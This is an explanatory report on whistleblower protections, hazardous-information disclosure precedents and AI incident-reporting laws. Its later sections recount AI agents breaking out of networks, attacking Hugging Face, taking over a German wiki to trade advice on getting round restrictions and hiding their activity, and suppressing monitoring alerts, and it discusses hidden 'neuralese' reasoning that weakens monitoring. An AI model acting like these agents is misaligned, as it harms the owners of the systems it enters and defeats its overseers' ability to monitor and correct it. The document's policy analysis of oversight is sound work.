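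MacLean was protected because his employer could not write its own exception to the whistleblower statute. An AI developer, by contrast, drafts the NDA, decides what is confidential, and is the first to judge whether an employee has broken the agreement. SB 53 stops the developer from using a contract to block certain reports to officials, but the developer can still forbid the employee to tell the public the same thing.

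### Closed channels for classified information

The MacLean ruling does not help an employee whose information is classified, but American law allows her to disclose it to certain recipients. Under the U.S. Code, a federal employee may take evidence of wrongdoing or danger to an Inspector General or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal staff. She may also take classified evidence to Congress if it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods and was classified by an agency outside the intelligence community.

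Staff of the Central Intelligence Agency and similar agencies fall outside that statute. U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* gives them a separate list of people they may report to, which includes their superiors, Inspectors General, the Director of National Intelligence, and members of the congressional intelligence committees. It protects contractors' employees as well as agency staff, and it covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. A contractor's employee at an American spy agency therefore has a clearer right to report a lawful but dangerous project than a contractor's employee at a frontier AI developer in California.

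A federal agency covered by section 2302 may not enforce an NDA against its staff unless the NDA states that whistleblower rights override it. A developer whose NDA fails to mention the federal trade secret immunity faces a much milder penalty.

A closed channel, like any rule based on who may receive information, leaves the insider dependent on the recipient, as MacLean found when he called the Inspector General's office.

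These channels need a recipient who is cleared to see the material, knows enough to understand it, and has the power to act. For AI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The EU's AI Office comes closer to meeting these requirements, but only for possible breaches of EU rules.

### Nuclear safety reports and weapons data

In the American nuclear industry, one law protects people who report safety problems and another restricts technical information. Section 211 of the *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* says an employer may not punish an employee for notifying it of an alleged violation of that act or of the Atomic Energy Act. Employees may also refuse to take part in an unlawful practice, if they have told the employer why it is unlawful, and may testify before Congress or in federal and state proceedings.

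Like the protections in California's section 1102.5, these depend on a violation. That is less of a problem in the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant and sets detailed conditions for running it. An engineer who notices a dangerous practice at a reactor can usually point to a rule or licence condition that forbids it. Frontier AI has no comparable rulebook, so many dangerous practices are lawful.

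The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Act calls this Restricted Data and excludes anything the government has declassified. The rule applies even if nobody has marked the information as classified, so a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has created Restricted Data. People often call this principle "born secret".

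Congress thus defined the dangerous subject, and the government decides what information about it to release. The two laws seldom conflict, because a report that a plant skipped its pump inspections does not involve bomb design. When a safety report does touch on something sensitive, the engineer can take it to a regulator that routinely handles such material.

AI developers don't have this advantage. A pump inspection and a bomb design are separate subjects, but the most serious warning about an AI model may be that it can help somebody make a weapon. The United States also has no body that licenses frontier models and could routinely examine the evidence for such a warning.

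### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government tried to apply the Atomic Energy Act to Howard Morland, a journalist who had never worked on weapons. He had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. In February the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear, but the magazine refused. The defendants said that any diligent reader could find everything in the article in the public domain.

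The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that public facts can become secret when somebody selects and combines them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren largely agreed. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. He also thought that assembling the published parts took expertise, because the writer had to know which facts mattered and guess correctly at the gaps. As an example of what a skilled person can extract from public material, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

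Warren thought that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not believe it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but people could repair that later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreparable. On 26 March he banned publication of the technical passages.

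He also wrote that he could find "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. That seems right for most debates about nuclear policy. But the magazine was claiming that the government's secrecy was futile because an outsider could find the secret, and the technical details were its evidence. If it had published only that conclusion, readers would have had to trust the magazine. An AI insider who says that a safeguard is useless has the same problem.

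Before issuing the ban, Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators: two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would have received security clearance and reported on the specific deletions within ten days. The parties did not agree to it. This was a pity, because the panel would have included people who understood the danger as well as why the public might need to know, a combination that courts and agencies rarely offer.

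At a closed hearing in June, Warren considered a request to lift the ban but left it in place. After other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

Forbidding one magazine to publish could work only as long as nobody else could find or assemble the same facts. This condition holds for model weights, which nobody can reconstruct by reading and thinking. It holds less well for training methods, which other laboratories may discover independently, and often not at all for the questions that get past a safeguard, because anyone with access to the model may stumble on them.

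### The H5N1 papers

Warren repeated a prediction from the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged both sides to settle. The group expected a similar conflict over another technology, such as recombinant DNA, that might produce facts too dangerous to publish while raising questions the public needed to discuss. Such a conflict arose in biology in 2011.

Two teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely passes between people but often kills those it infects. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The journals *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish the results.

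The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) on research that could be misused, reviewed both papers because the NIH had funded the studies. In December 2011 the board objected to publication of the methods sections, MDedge reports. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release. The board recommended that the journals print the papers with significant redactions and that only selected scientists receive the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant*. The recommendation was not binding. But the NIH agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

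This rule withheld details from the public based on their content, and shared them with scientists based on who the recipient was. Anyone could learn the general result, that a few changes might let bird flu spread between mammals, but only people with a good reason, such as looking for those changes in wild birds, would learn which ones they were.

The plan failed because no system existed for sharing the withheld parts. Somebody would have had to choose which scientists could see the methods, check who they were, send them the methods securely and stop them from passing the methods on, across countries with different laws. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together experts, including flu researchers, to consider the two papers. They concluded that nobody could create and regulate such a system quickly enough for redaction to work for these papers, but that the world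 might need such a system in future.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and twelve to six to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The board still saw some risk that the research could be misused. The American health secretary accepted its recommendations on 20 April, and both papers appeared within a few months.

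The votes do not show that redaction was a mistake, because the board had read revised papers and had since learned that its preferred compromise wasn't available. It had to choose between releasing the methods to everyone and withholding them from almost everyone, including people whose job was to detect the next pandemic. Six members still objected to publishing Fouchier's paper, so the experts disagreed about how dangerous the details were.

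AI has only part of a system for restricted sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed tiers for biological test results include one for trusted expert networks, which is roughly what the H5N1 papers lacked. But the companies decide which results are shared in that tier. An insider who thinks her employer has wrongly kept a result private can't send it to those experts herself without risking her job, and an outside expert may not know the result exists.

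### Software flaws and disclosure deadlines

Security researchers often find flaws in other people's software, so they have had far more practice at separating warnings from dangerous details than physicists or virologists. Their usual method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw privately sends the vendor, the company that makes the software, enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor writes and distributes a fix, and then one or both of them publish an explanation.

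If finders always waited for a fix, a vendor could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it, so finders often set a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that mediates between finders and vendors, normally publishes 45 days after its first report to the vendor. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix first. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team usually publishes anyway. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

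Threatening to publish details of an unrepaired flaw could put users at risk, but defenders of the practice argue that attackers may already have found the flaw and that vendors work faster under pressure. Project Zero's own figures are consistent with the claim about vendors. In 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, and only one flaw went past both its deadline and the short extension that the team sometimes grants. Vendors may have improved for other reasons too.

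In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that separates the warning from the details more cleanly than any of the earlier cases. Tim Willis, who leads the team, described it in a post called *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*. About a week after reporting a flaw to a vendor, the team announces publicly that the flaw exists. It names the vendor and the affected product, and gives the date of the report and the date when the 90 days run out. It withholds the technical description, any code that demonstrates the flaw, and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Google said it would follow the same policy for flaws that its AI system Big Sleep discovers.

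Early announcements are meant to help companies that build products from other people's software. A phone maker, for example, may depend on a component whose author has already written a fix, but the phone maker's customers remain exposed until it adopts that fix. The phone maker learns from the announcement that a fix is on the way, and customers learn when to start asking about it.

The announcement is also an attention hazard, because attackers learn from it which product to examine. This is a weak clue for a very large product, which could have thousands of places for a flaw, but it could be quite a strong one for a small product, particularly to somebody with good automated tools. Willis acknowledged that the policy might bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose code no other companies depend on, and for whom an early announcement has less benefit. Project Zero chose a trial partly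 to watch for such effects.

Coordinated disclosure relies on somebody being able to fix the flaw and on the finder being free to publish once the deadline passes, and AI insiders mostly lack both conditions.

AI developers can often meet the first condition when the flaw is in ordinary software, as with the flaws OpenAI's models discovered in July 2026. A flaw in a model is much harder to fix. A developer can block one set of questions that gets past a safeguard but may be unable to show that it has blocked every similar set. Retraining may take months and still not work. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Publishing the details 90 days later could then be as dangerous as publishing them on the first day.

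Developers don't meet the second condition for their own staff. Project Zero's researchers work for Google, so a vendor can't fire them unless the flaw is in one of Google's own products. An AI insider who told her managers that she would publish in 90 days would probably be fired before then. Neither OpenAI's policy for its American staff nor SB 53 sets a date after which she may tell the public that the problem exists.

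## What must companies report about incidents, and what may they withhold?

Some laws now require AI companies to tell a government about a danger by a set deadline, though no American statute sets a date after which an insider may tell the public. An official incident report lets details of a failure leave the company lawfully, without anyone breaking an NDA or risking a job. Its value depends on which failures count as incidents, who reads the reports, and how much of them the public sees.

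### What SB 53 requires developers to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very brief. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, provide a short and plain description, and say whether the event involved its own internal use of a model. The act doesn't require the developer to attach logs or test instructions, or to name anyone affected. An official who wanted to know why a safeguard failed would have to ask, and the act gives the office no express power to demand an answer.

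Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. This is risky for an insider, because the office is not among the recipients to whom SB 53 protects disclosures by safety staff. She would have to rely on section 1102.5, California's older whistleblower law, which covers only violations of law. An incident is not necessarily a violation, though a company's failure to report one could be.

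Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Under the reporting duty, stealing or tampering with model weights counts only if it kills or injures someone, while the whistleblower definition that Luskin quotes also includes property damage. The fourth kind, which matters most for the incidents of 2026, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

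OpenAI still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it had found, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage near the catastrophic threshold, so the duty to report the attack probably depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The company could argue that breaking out of a network is different from deceiving its owner. California could reply that the agents hid what they were doing, and that a test of hacking skills is not a test designed to provoke deception. Either side might win, so California's AI incident law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, even though it is the worst AI incident disclosed so far.

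The deadline has a similar weakness, because it runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident and the act doesn't define that word. One OpenAI team had seen unpermitted internet access in late May, weeks before the company's leaders understood the problem. If one team's observation counts as a discovery, a badly organised company can miss the deadline without realising it, but if it doesn't, a company gets more time when staff are slow to tell its leaders about a problem.

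Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries could be more useful than the incident reports, because a company can create a serious danger before it releases anything. But they cover only risks that the company has chosen to assess.

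### Which grounds for secrecy protect the public?

SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents it publishes, such as its safety framework, because anyone may read them. Incident reports go only to officials, and the act exempts them from California's public records law instead of giving the developer a right to redact them.

Companies may redact published documents on several grounds, which protect different people. Redacting trade secrets protects the company, except where the secret is itself dangerous. Redactions for public safety or national security protect everyone else, provided the company invokes those grounds honestly. Cybersecurity redactions can do either. Withholding details of how a developer guards its model weights could make it harder for a thief to steal a dangerous model, but it could also spare the company embarrassment about poor security. Companies may also redact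 information to comply with other laws, which might cover something as ordinary as an employee's personal data.

The developer must justify each redaction. For a dangerous detail, it can easily write a useful justification, such as that the missing passage lists questions that defeat a biological safeguard. Readers then learn that the weakness exists but not how to exploit it. They learn much less if the justification is only "commercially sensitive". No official approves the redactions before publication, though an investigator could later compare the published version with the full text, which the developer must keep.

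The exemption for incident reports doesn't separate hazardous details from harmless ones. It covers both a working method of attack and the fact that an attack took place in June. Some confidentiality is sensible, because a company will write more candidly if its first, uncertain account doesn't appear in a newspaper the next day, and because a new report may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed. Neither reason lasts forever, but the act sets no date for making the harmless parts of a report public.

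From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers should be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which company had them. So few companies fall under the act that even a detailed breakdown by type might identify one.

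SB 53 also doesn't require a developer whose model attacks an organisation to tell that organisation. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, but a victim that needs to change its passwords quickly depends on the developer choosing to warn it, on other laws requiring notice, or on its own security staff noticing the attack.

### Incident reports in New York and the European Union

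New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a much shorter deadline. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, so companies may have to report an event under the EU law even if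 it falls far below most of California's thresholds.

A voluntary code of practice describes how providers can comply. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other kinds. The code also calls for far more information than California does, including the chain of events, the people affected and an analysis of the cause. The company must then send updates and a final report.

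| Law | Deadline for the company | Who receives the report | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |
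| EU AI Act and code of practice | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No required summary of incidents |

The EU therefore asks companies for the fullest reports but promises the public the least information about them, and its officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. This is defensible if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to act on what it learns, but outsiders will have little chance to notice if it doesn't.

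### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over parts of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. They were supposed only to read the site but found a way to write to it through a web request, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (*Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент*, 2026). *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits. The agents used the pages to exchange advice on how to complete tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

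The people running the wiki saw the effects first. A moderator began deleting pages in June, and on 19 June one agent warned the others that a clean-up seemed to be moving through the site alphabetically, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises Reuters' reporting. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the agents' messages in late August, along with signs that OpenAI employees had visited the site after the agents' activity.

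OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) says OpenAI officials had by then known for weeks and had kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) also says weeks, but her later article on the firings at OpenAI says months. The difference matters because any legal deadline would have started when the company found out.

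LB.ua, citing Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), reports that by 8 September the European Commission had received an official report from OpenAI and begun an inquiry. It doesn't say when OpenAI sent the report. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice, OpenAI should have sent its first report within five days of learning of it. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the incident a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that. OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market applies.

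OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training and testing, and that its own disclosures needed to expand. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so would not have belonged in a report on it. The industry does lack a clear standard, as the gaps in SB 53 show. But that is a weaker excuse for not telling the site's operators, because OpenAI didn't need a standard to write to a moderator who was deleting thousands of strange pages. Neither Reuters nor Outlook Business mentions any warning to the operators.

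### The Australian portal and the notices to more than 100 organisations

Much less is public about an intrusion in Australia. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics in June 2026. California claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites. Neither Myrow nor International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says when OpenAI found out or when it told the Australian government, so readers cannot judge whether the company acted promptly.

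To judge any of these cases, a reader would need to know when the company learned of the incident, when it told the victim, when it told a government, and when it told the public. These dates would not help an attacker once somebody has fixed the weakness, but they would show whether the company had delayed disclosing the incident.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on its models' past activity. Around 1 October, it announced that it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That count covers notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI said that some models had used internet access in unintended ways, or had lacked the restrictions it now considers ideal.

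It is sensible to tell each affected organisation what happened to it and to tell the public how many organisations were affected. Each organisation can use the details to repair its systems, and the public doesn't need them for that. Security researchers handle software flaws in a similar way, but Project Zero's early notices name the product and give a date after which the details normally follow. OpenAI's announcement gave a total, which doesn't let someone who uses one of those organisations' services tell whether her data was involved.

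Still, the notices promote openness. More than 100 outsiders now know something about these incidents. They have signed no employment contract with OpenAI and can't be fired by it, so they can usually publish what they have learned, as Hugging Face did.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Around the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. In his announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he invited anyone with information about the incidents to contact his office.

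On 16 November the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models and let its agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

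The complaint alleges that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that after the attack, OpenAI withheld information the state needed. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but his office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

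According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The quotation comes from The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which relays the trade publication CyberScoop. If the description is accurate, OpenAI withheld from a law enforcement agency parts of messages it had already sent outside the company. It might have had good reasons, such as protecting a victim that had asked for confidentiality. But the usual argument for basing disclosure rules on the recipient is that officials can safely see what the public can't, and that argument fails if officials receive much the same version as the public.

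OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow that the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. Both sides' accounts of the investigation could be true, since a company can brief investigators several times and still not hand over the documents they need to check what it told them. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

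The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law, not SB 53. Neither the complaint's opening nor the accounts by the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mention an incident report filed under SB 53 or information from an insider. The state may have received either without disclosing it, because both kinds of report are exempt from the public records law and a prosecutor has good reason to protect a source. The older laws may also be easier to use, since Bonta doesn't have to prove a risk of 50 casualties to show that a company misled people.

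The lawsuit could make it safer for insiders to come forward. The federal immunity for trade secrets and section 1102.5 both require a suspected violation of law. An employee with evidence that OpenAI misled the public about its testing can now cite a violation that the state alleges. She would still need to avoid handing over a trade secret if she wanted the full protection of section 1102.5.

The suit may, however, discourage companies from publishing safety findings. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a later OpenAI research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less would have been safer. This is an argument for compulsory reporting, because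 if every developer has to report, the one that volunteers the most isn't put at a disadvantage.

The financial penalties look small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted each of the 80 cases once. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order to improve monitoring would probably matter more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might see only part of it, because judges often let companies keep trade secrets under seal and a settlement could end the case before trial.

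### Should a federal law replace the states' rules?

Congress could override, or pre-empt, state laws like SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. In an executive order that December, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to pre-empt those that conflicted with his policy. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53's reporting duties stayed in force.

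Supporters of pre-emption object to rules that differ from state to state. A developer that discovers an incident on a Friday could soon have to report it to New York by Monday, to California within 15 days and to the European Union as well, each with its own definition of an incident. The people best able to write those reports are also the ones trying to stop the damage. Supporters also argue that a federal agency could compare incidents across the industry and show the evidence to weapons or hacking experts with security clearances, which California's emergency services office may struggle to do.

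Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2026, he and a bipartisan group of his colleagues also asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, citing the recent incidents and warnings from insiders. These positions are consistent because federal rules can set a minimum that states may exceed, as many environmental laws do, instead of a maximum.

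Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal standard. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed up to the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would spare developers duplicate work, but it would leave California relying on a report it might never see.

As a compromise, SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules, and breaking them counts as breaking SB 53. This removes most of the duplication without leaving a period when nobody has to report. The state's report needs only a date and a few short statements, so filing it separately also seems a modest burden compared with the risk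 of having no reporting duty at all.

The effect of a federal law would depend on how Congress worded it. A narrow law could replace only the deadlines for incident reports. A broad one that barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models might also remove SB 53's protections for employees and give OpenAI a defence against Bonta's suit, even though he based it on general laws rather than laws about AI. Myrow notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has opened its own industry-wide investigation, but that such inquiries can take years.

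## What happened when OpenAI researchers talked to an outside safety researcher?

An insider worried about a new model may want an outside expert's opinion that week rather than wait for a government inquiry, which can take years. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a leak about the design of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's investigators had asked about the three researchers' conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling.

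### A proposal to keep models' reasoning readable

An AI model passes text through a stack of processing layers, perhaps a hundred in the largest models. A hard problem needs more steps than one pass allows, so the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. These notes are its "chain of thought". Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that developers can read them to catch a model trying to deceive its makers.

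A model needs fewer notes if its designers send the data through some layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model. If the data go through the two middle layers three times, they get eight rounds of processing before the model writes anything. The loop carries a list of thousands of numbers, which nobody yet knows how to read. Researchers call such hidden reasoning "neuralese".

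In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve readable reasoning. Wang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were co-authors.

The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing AI designs that would write down fewer of their steps. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki.

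By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's notes. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

Greenblatt had a second reason to talk to OpenAI's staff that month, because METR had contracted him to help analyse the agents' logs from the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from METR, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on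 OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

So Greenblatt was both helping to investigate OpenAI and campaigning for limits on the models it might build. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI had approved contact with him on both subjects. But a conversation could easily move from one to the other, and permission to discuss the logs of an attack would not obviously cover discussing the design of a new model.

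### The report on Astra's design

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used looped layers, a technique called "recurrent depth". According to Hashim, the site's anonymous source had "knowledge of Astra's development". The technique can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model, but it could make the model's reasoning harder to follow. Greenblatt wrote that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

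Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny that Astra used loops. As Astral Codex Ten explains his argument, developers have been adding layers for years, and a loop that doubles the depth makes monitoring no harder than doubling the number of ordinary layers would. On that view, the danger would come from looping so many times that the model hardly needed to write anything.

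That is a reasonable argument if the figure is right. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so the public learned how Astra compared with an undisclosed number. Competitors gained little from the comparison, and outsiders couldn't check it. The comparison does show that a company can reveal something about a model's architecture when it wants to reassure people, whereas an employee who gave a less reassuring figure would risk being fired.

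Pachocki also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor. Academic researchers had described looped models years earlier, but news that a leading company had apparently found them worth using gives competitors a reason to try them, even without any technical detail. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and it could harm the public as well as OpenAI.

The dismissed researchers shared this worry. In their open letter, they deny being The Information's source and say the article "undermined our own work" to get companies to limit such designs. That is a plausible reason not to have leaked it, though they gave it only after losing their jobs.

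Secrecy wouldn't necessarily have prevented a race. Companies can hardly agree to avoid a design if none of them will admit to considering it. Koch also points out that OpenAI released Astra two days after Pachocki's statement, although OpenAI states in its documentation that the model is harder to monitor. Competitors could have drawn conclusions from that without a leak.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

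Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

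A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI would not identify the researchers, the outside organisation or the information when the Journal broke the news on 1 October. Nolan adds that, according to Bloomberg, at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's "infrastructure". That might mean the design of Astra or the computer systems that OpenAI runs its models on.

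On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed in full. The company agreed that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry, said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and stood by the dismissals. It did not say how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

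| Point in dispute | What the researchers say | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" |
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their jobs | It had not approved the use of Signal, but that was not the only reason |
| Why it dismissed Korbak | It told him the reason was how he communicated with METR | It found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes |
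| Why it dismissed Balesni | It told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations | The same |
| Why it dismissed Wang | It told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself |
| Safety concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

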